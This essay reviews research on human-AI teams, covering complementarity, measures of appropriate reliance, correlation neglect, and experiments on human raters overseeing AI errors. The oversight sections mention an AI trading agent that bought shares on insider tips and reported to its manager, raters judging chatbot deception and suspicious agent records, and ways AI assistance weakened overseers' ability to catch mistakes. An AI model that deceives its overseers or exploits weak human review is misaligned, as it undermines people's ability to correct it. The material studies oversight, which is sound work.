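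The advantage was greatest on open questions with many possible diagnoses. This would be expected if right answers tend to coincide while wrong ones scatter. Three votes for one disease stand out when the other votes are split among three different diseases. On a yes-or-no question, wrong answers are all the same, so they don't scatter. A pair of one human and one AI can't form a majority when they disagree, so it needs another way to decide between them, such as comparing how confident each is.

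These results look much better than those of Vaccaro and colleagues, and the fixed rule may be part of the reason. In over 95 percent of the systems in their sample, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. But the comparison is loose, because a large group has more chances to cancel out its errors than a pair does, and the simulated groups diagnosed written cases rather than patients. Fixed rules also don't always help much. The routers that Shi and colleagues tried on safety tasks did only slightly better on average than the better single source. Pooling also takes more work, because several professionals have to diagnose the same case, and must do so before seeing the AI's answer to keep their votes independent.

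### Whether complementarity is the right goal

If complementarity is so hard to reach, it may be the wrong standard for human-AI teams. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity* raises several objections to it. One is that it is purely relative. A human who is right 30 percent of the time and an AI that is right 35 percent of the time show complementarity if they reach 40 percent together, but nobody should rely on them. With a perfect AI, complementarity is impossible, even though a human who accepted all its answers would never be wrong. A good overall score can also hide the fact that the team has become worse for one group of patients while improving for the rest.

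Another objection is that a small gain in accuracy may not justify the extra time it takes. The paper describes a hypothetical forensic laboratory that compares the voices in robbery calls with those of suspects. An expert examiner, Clarice, and a speaker recognition tool are both accurate within the conditions for which the laboratory has validated the tool, and they usually agree. Working through a case together makes them slightly more accurate, but every extra round takes up Clarice's time, and she must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. This extra work lengthens the queue at the courts. The laboratory accepts complementarity only when it takes little extra work.

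The paper gives a formula for this: the net gain is the team's improvement over its better member, minus the time and other resources the interaction takes, converted at a rate the institution must choose. Suppose a better arrangement brought the invented team to 83 percent, 3 points above the AI alone, and the human spent two minutes on each of the 1,000 outputs. That is about 33 hours of work, or 11 hours for each point gained. The team is worth having if the employer values a point of accuracy more than 11 hours of a reviewer's time, which no experiment can settle.

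Complementarity, like accuracy, can be measured only when the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to believe the AI about the current patient. It may also disappear when the vendor updates the AI or the doctor's habits change. These limits are a further objection to complementarity, but they apply equally to accuracy, which is still considered worth measuring. To measure complementarity, an evaluator must record the human's answer and the AI's answer as well as the team's.

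The paper proposes treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as validation, training and monitoring after updates. It advises regulators not to make complementarity compulsory, because organisations would then work towards a yes-or-no label and neglect the rest. That seems right. Most of the objections are to the label more than to the comparison behind it, and they become much weaker once evaluators report how large the gain was, how accurate the team was in absolute terms, how it did for different groups and what it cost.

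Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the relevant measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the law required a human to judge the chatbot's outputs, the employer could choose only between 70 percent accuracy without the AI and 78 percent with it. The AI's 80 percent accuracy on its own would still be worth knowing, because lawmakers might want to weigh the 2 points lost to the requirement against what they hope to gain from it.

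Even where the AI is allowed to decide alone, the more accurate option can be the worse one, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the AI in the invented example wrongly passes 120 unsafe outputs and wrongly blocks 80 safe ones. The human catches 30 of those unsafe outputs but, out of caution, blocks another 50 safe ones. The team then passes 90 unsafe outputs and blocks 130 safe ones, making 220 errors compared with the AI's 200. If passing an unsafe output does ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the AI's errors add up to 1,280 units of harm and the team's to 1,030, so the employer should keep the human. If blocking a safe output were ten times as harmful instead, the totals would be 920 for the AI and 1,390 for the team.

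## How people combine their own judgement with the AI's

To benefit fully from both their own judgement and the AI's, a reviewer must follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The reviewer in the invented example often failed to do this. The reviewer and the AI disagreed on 300 of the 1,000 outputs, and the final verdict was wrong on 120 of those. If an employer doesn't know why the reviewer went wrong, urging them to trust the AI more, or less, could make things worse.

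### What counts as relying well

Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so one can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best choice. Asking people how much they trust an AI therefore doesn't show how much they rely on it.

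Under the usual definition, a person relies on an AI appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this definition in 10 of the 22 papers they reviewed. Ten others followed Schemmer and colleagues, who count only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. When the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Researchers who use this narrower definition have to record the person's own answer before showing them the AI's advice.

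| Human's first verdict | AI's verdict | Final verdict | Outputs | Usual definition | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 600 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 150 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 50 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 70 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
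| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

The same reviewer therefore over-relied 170 times on the usual definition and 70 times on the narrower one. Schemmer and colleagues summarise the disagreements in two rates, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

- relative AI reliance = of the cases in which the human was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the human switched to the right answer = 150 ÷ 200 = 75 percent
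- relative self-reliance = of the cases in which the human was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the human kept the right answer = 30 ÷ 100 = 30 percent

A perfect reviewer would score 100 percent on both. The remaining two papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis used different terms again, under which the 150 successful switches count as "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing published rates of over-reliance has to check which definition each paper used.

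All these definitions judge reliance by how the case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this can be unfair. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. Accepting the AI's prediction was appropriate in one case and over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. The paper proposes judging the strategy instead, so that accepting the AI's answer is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By this standard, a reviewer who knew only that the AI was right in two out of three disagreements should have accepted its verdict every time. Overruling it 80 times was under-reliance, even though 30 of those decisions turned out well.

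Automation bias, or accepting an automated output without enough checking, is one possible cause of over-reliance, but each can occur without the other. A reviewer who approves a correct verdict without reading the output shows automation bias, but this isn't over-reliance because the verdict was right. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, as when a reviewer studies a wrong output carefully and still accepts it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence of how people checked, such as how long they spent or which documents they opened.

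### Where the 220 failures come from

In 100 of the team's 220 failures, the human and the AI started with the same wrong verdict, so the reviewer saw no disagreement to prompt a second look. Better advice about when to trust the AI would not have helped, because neither had the right answer. The employer would need to add something new, such as another source of evidence, or train the human or the AI on the kind of output that both get wrong.

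An AI's agreement with people can also make their wrong answer harder to correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. When both systems gave the right answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time. When a team was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 percent of the time.

In another 70 failures, the human reviewer began with the right answer and gave it up. The team already had the right answer, so the remedy is to help the reviewer keep it or spot the AI's mistake. An explanation can do this if it lets the reviewer check the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* compares two tasks. An AI that finds a way through a maze can draw the path, which a person can check at a glance. An AI that wrongly calls a film review positive can highlight the words that influenced it, but those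 words may be positive even though the review as a whole is not. Most explanations in experiments resemble the highlighted words, which may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

In the last 50 failures, the reviewer overruled an AI that was right. The reviewer needed a reason to defer to the AI, such as its record on similar outputs or evidence that was easy to check.

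A remedy for one kind of failure can worsen another. The reviewer followed the AI in 220 disagreements, and the AI was right in 150 of them. If a general warning made the reviewer reject a random tenth of those 220 verdicts, it would correct 7 errors and introduce 15. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think harder before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

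*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the first approach worked better. Cognitive forcing and second opinions improved appropriate reliance overall, while displaying the AI's uncertainty and two common kinds of explanation had no effect. But the participants in 20 of the 22 papers were novices, who may have lacked the knowledge to catch the AI's mistakes however carefully they looked.

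### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

The usual definition can also produce contradictory advice. The invented team did worse than the AI alone, which suggests the reviewer should have followed the AI more. But over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, which suggests following it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

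Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final answer follows the AI. The invented reviewer followed the AI in 220 of 300 disagreements, a reliance level of 73 percent. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and makes the best possible use of them. If that information always showed who was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 200 of the 300 disagreements.

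| Way of deciding | Correct outputs |
|---|---:|
| Follow the AI in the 200 disagreements where it is right | 900 |
| Follow the AI in 220 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 880 |
| Follow the AI every time | 800 |
| The actual team | 780 |

The drop from 900 to 880 correct outputs is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong overall rate. The further drop to 780 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Teaching this reviewer to follow the AI slightly less often would recover at most 20 outputs, and only if the reviewer also chose perfectly. The larger problem is that the reviewer could hardly tell good advice from bad. They followed the AI in 75 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 70 percent of those where it was wrong. Following it in 220 disagreements picked at random would have given about 773 correct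 outputs, close to the team's 780.

This calculation assumes that the outputs contained clues to when the human was right. Without such clues, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 300 disagreements and score 800, and the reviewer's 73 percent would be too low rather than too high. Whether a person relies too much or too little on the AI therefore depends on what the person could have known, which researchers can only estimate in most real tasks.

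Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help and did better than either people or the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed the over-reliance but found that it reduced performance very little. Most of the shortfall from ideal performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Their main estimates treat the collected data as if they were the whole truth, which exaggerates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

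In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Some saw a heatmap of the words behind the AI's prediction, and others learned how accurate the AI was. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that knew the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by combining their answers with the AI's. The experiment was therefore a poor test of complementarity, however well people used the advice.

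A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows that people can score higher on their use of AI advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75 percent of trials. People rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, or 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong. This was better than rejecting advice at random, but they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in only 64 percent of trials, whereas accepting it every time would have scored 75. Splitting the advice by type of input and adding explanations raised the score from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because people followed the AI more often.

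### When people could not have known better

Calling a shortfall human error implies that the person could have done better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments cannot show this. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 included a version of the experiment that gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best answer.

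In a hypothetical study, people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80 percent accurate and that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents, but not how many flights are late. Those who see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

How much people should trust a delay warning depends on the share of flights that are late, which the description omits. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its delay warnings are right 80 percent of the time. If one flight in ten is late, they are right only 31 percent of the time, and people should usually book anyway. The imaginary participants also see a confidence score for each prediction, but the description doesn't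 make clear whether that score accounts for which outcome the AI predicted. People will fill these gaps with different guesses, so the researchers can't tell whether a poor decision came from a bad guess or bad reasoning.

Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing each choice with the best choice given the available information. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry. Once participants have enough information, researchers can ask where they went wrong. They may have started with a wrong idea of how often an event such as a delay occurs, misread the display, given the evidence the wrong weight, or made a poor choice given what they believed.

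The objection doesn't make the scores wrong, because they measure the team's performance regardless of who is at fault. It does change what an employer should do when a team performs worse than its AI. Suppose the employer told the hypothetical reviewer that the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the human 70 percent. The AI could then be right in anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of their disagreements, depending on how far their errors overlapped. The reviewer would need outcome feedback from past disagreements to know that the true figure was 67 percent, and experiments rarely provide it.

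### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a reviewer with enough information can give it the wrong weight. A common mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A calculation in log-odds shows how this happens. The odds that an output is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean that the two are equally likely, positive log-odds mean that the output is more likely to be unsafe, and negative log-odds mean that it is more likely to be safe. Independent pieces of evidence can be added together on this scale.

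Suppose a reviewer is checking a chatbot's answer about a household chemical and starts from an even chance that it is unsafe. The reviewer and the AI judge both detect a phrase typical of dangerous instructions, which counts as +1.0 towards unsafe. The reviewer also recognises the passage from a school safety leaflet, which counts as −1.5. The AI judge has no information about the leaflet, so it reports +1.0 and labels the answer unsafe.

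| Evidence | Counted once | Counted twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| The phrase, as the reviewer sees it | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| The leaflet | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| The AI's report of the same phrase | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability that the output is unsafe | 38% | 62% |

The AI's report gives the reviewer no new information, so the total should stay at −0.5 and the verdict should be "safe". A reviewer who counts the report as new evidence reaches +0.5 and changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. This need not be automation bias, because the reviewer may have read everything carefully. The AI's report is also accurate, given the information available to it.

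This reviewer would have avoided the error by giving the AI's report less than half its face value, which would have kept the total below zero. But if the AI's +1.0 had come from evidence the reviewer hadn't seen, the correct total would have been +0.5, and discounting the report that much would have let an unsafe output through. The right weight depends on where the AI's evidence comes from, which a verdict of "unsafe" alone doesn't show.

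In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

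### When a stronger AI makes the team worse

Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University have built correlation neglect into mathematical models of a human-AI team. In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of the AI's help equals the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly. People perform worse with the AI's help when the loss is larger than the value.

Kong and colleagues extended this to yes-or-no decisions. They write λ for the overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. They also measure trust, β, as a multiplier on the weight that the person gives the AI, so that 1 means no discount. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, the AI's help can do harm only if

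λ > 1 − β/2

With full trust, this means an overlap of more than 50 percent. The next table applies these formulas to a fully trusting person who is right 76 percent of the time when working alone.

| Overlap | The AI's help does harm if the AI alone is right less than | The AI alone beats the team if it is right more than |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | Never harmful | 82% |
| 70% | 67% | 79% |
| 90% | 74% | 77% |
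| 100% | 76% | 76% |

The team shows complementarity between the two figures in each row. This range shrinks as the overlap grows, and it disappears when the AI adds nothing new. In Amin and colleagues' earlier model, where people estimate a quantity instead of choosing between two answers, the range disappears before the overlap is complete.

The formulas also show that improving an AI can make the team worse. At 90 percent overlap, replacing an AI that is no better than a coin toss with one that is right 65 percent of the time lowers the person's accuracy from 76 to about 75 percent, because the better AI mostly repeats, more strongly, what the person already knows. This small loss reverses as the AI improves further, but the AI must be right 74 percent of the time before its help does more good than harm.

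Kong and colleagues then estimated trust and overlap from the data set described earlier, in which workers answered each question before and after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or Llama. The workers gave the AI only 0.285 times the weight that a perfectly rational person would have given it (95 percent interval 0.246 to 0.322). At that level of trust, the AI's help could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86 percent. The estimated overlap was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. The data also ruled out the assumption that workers ignored the overlap completely.

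The model's most striking prediction did not apply to these workers, whose main mistake was trusting the AI too little. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70 percent of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o 92 percent of the time and raised the team's accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. A similar rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for teams with the weaker Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest this was because workers could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, while the rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question.

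Overlap may be much higher in other work, such as when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, the researchers suggest that when an AI is likely to confirm a radiologist's wrong diagnosis, the screen could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to consult other sources. This would address cases where both are wrong, but the designers would need to predict when those cases were likely to occur.

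### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also give an AI far too much weight. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some participants could consult an AI.

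The researchers deliberately used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was almost always wrong on these questions, so the results don't show how accurate people become with AI in general. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, but every stronger model tested failed on the hardest one.

When no money was at stake, people without the AI gave the right answer 27.5 percent of the time and people with it 9.2 percent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without the AI and 6 percent with it. Guessing on questions they would otherwise have declined could not by itself have reduced the number of right answers. The AI must also have led people to give wrong answers where they would have been right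 by themselves, as in the 70 cases where the invented reviewer gave up a correct verdict.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants never saw the model's name and may have had good experiences with other chatbots, so following this one could have seemed reasonable to them. Hullman and colleagues' objection also applies here.

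The experiments with payment suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the version that reminded them of this before every question, payment reduced how often they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six, and raised the share of right answers among people with the AI from 11 to 16 percent. The advice was no better than before, so they must already have been able to resist some of it. They still did worse than people without the AI, who were right 27 percent of the time. At the average rates in this experiment, a participant with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 3 cents.

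The participants who undervalued GPT-4o had written down an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas those in the film experiments had not. People who have already committed to an answer may be slower to change it, which would prevent some over-reliance and cause some under-reliance. The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed compared the two procedures directly, using predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Guo and colleagues question whether the two groups were really so similar, because the best achievable score differed between them.

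## Teams whose task is to catch an AI's errors

A person who checks an AI is useful mainly when the AI is wrong, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer's performance. The AI may make so few errors that catching or missing them barely changes overall accuracy.

### Two rates instead of one score

The correction rate is the share of cases the AI got wrong that the human gets right. The false alarm rate is the share of cases the AI got right that the human gets wrong, whichever way the AI had ruled. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejected every verdict on a safe-or-unsafe question would correct every error, but would also raise a false alarm on every correct verdict. A reviewer who copies the AI scores zero on both.

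If a is the AI's accuracy, c the correction rate and f the false alarm rate, then

- accuracy of the final verdicts = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

| The invented reviewer | Without the AI's verdict | With the AI's verdict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correction rate | 50% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 25% | 6.25% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% |

The AI in this example is right 80 percent of the time, so false alarms carry four times as much weight in the score as corrections. The fall in false alarms therefore outweighed the larger fall in corrections.

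The more accurate the AI, the less the score depends on corrections. If the AI were right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer who went from correcting half of its errors to correcting none would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. Lowering the false alarm rate by about one point would offset this loss, so the reviewer could score as well as before without catching any errors.

The more accurate the AI, the lower the reviewer's false alarm rate must also be. The final verdicts are more accurate than the AI's own only if corrections outnumber false alarms. For a reviewer who corrects half the AI's errors, the share of correct verdicts wrongly overturned must be below 12.5 percent when the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and below about 1 percent when it is right 98 percent of the time.

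### Help that reduced corrections

In an October 2026 study measuring corrections, Shi and colleagues recruited 416 people online to judge 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements. For some items, participants judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. For others, they judged whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether the record of an AI agent's work looked suspicious.

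The researchers wanted material on which people and AI both make mistakes, so they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent. They dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model scored 95.8 percent. The results therefore apply to hard cases, and everyday reviewing would probably involve fewer AI errors.

Without help, committees of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 percent. Only the committee was right on 12.7 percent and only Sonnet on 15.5 percent, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would score 78.0 percent. The committees were slightly less accurate than Google's Gemini 3 Flash but corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets, so a less accurate judge can be the more useful checker. The two models' errors had a correlation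 of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a committee.

One kind of help was the shuffled list of candidate answers described earlier, which Sonnet wrote. Shi and colleagues hoped that seeing alternatives would help people to recognise when the model's favourite was wrong. The other kind, called iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini:

1. Gemini states the aim of the task, splits it into subtasks and explains why each is relevant.
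2. It answers each subtask several times. Its confidence is the share of those attempts that fall into the largest group of matching answers.
3. The screen shows the high-confidence answers already filled in, and the rater can edit them. The rater answers the remaining subtasks.
4. Gemini either splits the unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response, which the rater reviews.

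| AI whose errors count | Help for the raters | Accuracy | Correction rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet | None | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet | Candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Gemini | None | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| Gemini | Subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

The false alarm rates were calculated from the study's other figures. With either kind of help, people raised fewer false alarms but corrected far fewer errors. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with candidate answers and to 84.9 percent with subtasks. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop, because overall accuracy barely changed with candidate answers and improved modestly with subtasks.

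When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters seldom chose the right one. Among raters who picked a listed answer, only 11 percent chose correctly on the deception questions, and 16 percent did on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The raters could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, though the reasons for its favourite may have sounded more convincing. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The answer key counted the report as honest, and all three unaided raters agreed. Three other raters read a case for each answer, and all three called the report deceptive.

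Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge, which left raters little to do, so they mostly looked over its work. In one item, raters chose which of two replies suited a user worried about streaming's effect on art. The unaided raters all picked the reply that the user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks included judging which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had chosen the other reply for both. All three raters who saw this chose that reply too. Shi and colleagues picked such cases because the effect was large, so the cases illustrate how help can mislead people but not how often it does.

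The study does not prove that the help caused the drop. People were recruited separately for each condition, and it is unclear from the records whether they were assigned at random. Each method also used only one model, so any difference between the methods could be due to the difference between Sonnet and Gemini. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they were tested alone but not when they were helping raters, so some of the harm may have come from poorer advice. On one of these datasets, accuracy was 26.3 points lower when raters saw candidate answers.

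The researchers fixed two problems in the comparison between conditions. On one dataset, older ratings had given the unaided committees about seven votes per question, while the aided ones had about three, and larger committees are more accurate. On another, the software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of their formatting. The drop that remains after these fixes is large and appears with both methods, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

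### Deciding which cases need a person

If seeing the AI's answer makes people repeat its errors, an organisation can collect the human and AI judgements separately and let a router choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the confidence measure, how it was rescaled, and which model was paired with aided or unaided people. For each configuration, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which nobody could have known in advance. Even so, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. Some routers did help. With all the test items pooled, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy from 67 to 68 percent, but a perfect router (the oracle) would have scored 79.

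A router has to recognise the AI's errors, and the AI's confidence doesn't reliably indicate them. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule rejected 39 correct human verdicts because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. Another rule, fitted to Gemini, chose Gemini every time and missed all 418 corrections people could have made. Helping the raters can also undo a router's good decisions. In the trading agent case, Sonnet's confidence was low, so a router would have passed the case to a person, who would probably have been right without help and wrong with it.

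Routing worked better in an earlier fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the majority vote of human raters 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human raters 71.3 percent. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the checker's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent. This probably overstates the gain slightly, because the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it.

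A follow-up on more varied material found almost no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, and paired over 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and the human majority 49.9 percent. The best router reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

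Confidence-based routing seems to suit errors caused by missing or conflicting facts, because the AI tends to give different answers when it repeats the task. It is poor at finding errors that the AI makes consistently, and an overseer looking for deception is likely to encounter many of those.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also varied what the human raters saw, using ten separate groups that averaged 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI checker's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

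Only one version clearly improved accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. It showed raters the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters gained from the AI's research without adopting its mistakes. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, their false alarm rate fell from 28.7 to 20.7 percent. Where it was wrong, their correction rate was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the unaided group, a difference that could easily be chance.

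Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict had the lowest false alarm rate, about 14 percent, but they corrected significantly fewer errors than the unaided group. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed them. They may have ignored the arguments because there was a lot to read.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with more raters and used their majority vote on the low-confidence sentences, the combined system reached 91.3 percent. Some of those raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than working unaided. An arrangement that passes a joint test may therefore need retesting once its reviewers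 gain experience.

Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The AI's help reduced people's corrections of its errors in Shi and colleagues' study but did not measurably do so here, where most of the benefit came from people adopting the AI's right answers.

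Dividing up a review can remove the question that the overseer is supposed to answer. This happened with an earlier form of subtask delegation that Shi and colleagues tried, which failed completely on the low-confidence deception questions. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later made the model explain how each subtask served the aim of the review.

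### Looking for reasons to agree

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. This suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough for a person to oversee a more knowledgeable AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and proposed a less encouraging explanation: people gave their own answer when they already knew it and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

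Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses at the rest, which gives an expected score of 65 percent. An AI answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, and is equally accurate on those the reviewer knows and those the reviewer doesn't. If the reviewer answers the familiar questions and copies the AI on the others, the team scores 30 + 56 = 86 percent. The team shows complementarity, although the reviewer has never examined one of the AI's answers. If a new version of the AI gets all the familiar questions right and is still 80 percent accurate on the others, the AI and the team both score 86 percent, and the reviewer catches none of the remaining errors.

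The transcripts fit this explanation only in part. On exam questions about general knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read and so could not answer from their own knowledge. But hard questions could produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people used. The reanalysis therefore gives a reason to doubt that the participants were catching the model's errors, but it does not show that they were not.

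Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was. They estimated again after seeing the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and gave a final estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75 percent. Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

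Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the guidance and 74 percent without it, so neither group did better than accepting GPT-4's answers. Researching the questions made participants more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less than when the answers were right. Many treated finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. The guidance was also mediocre. Experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions on the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

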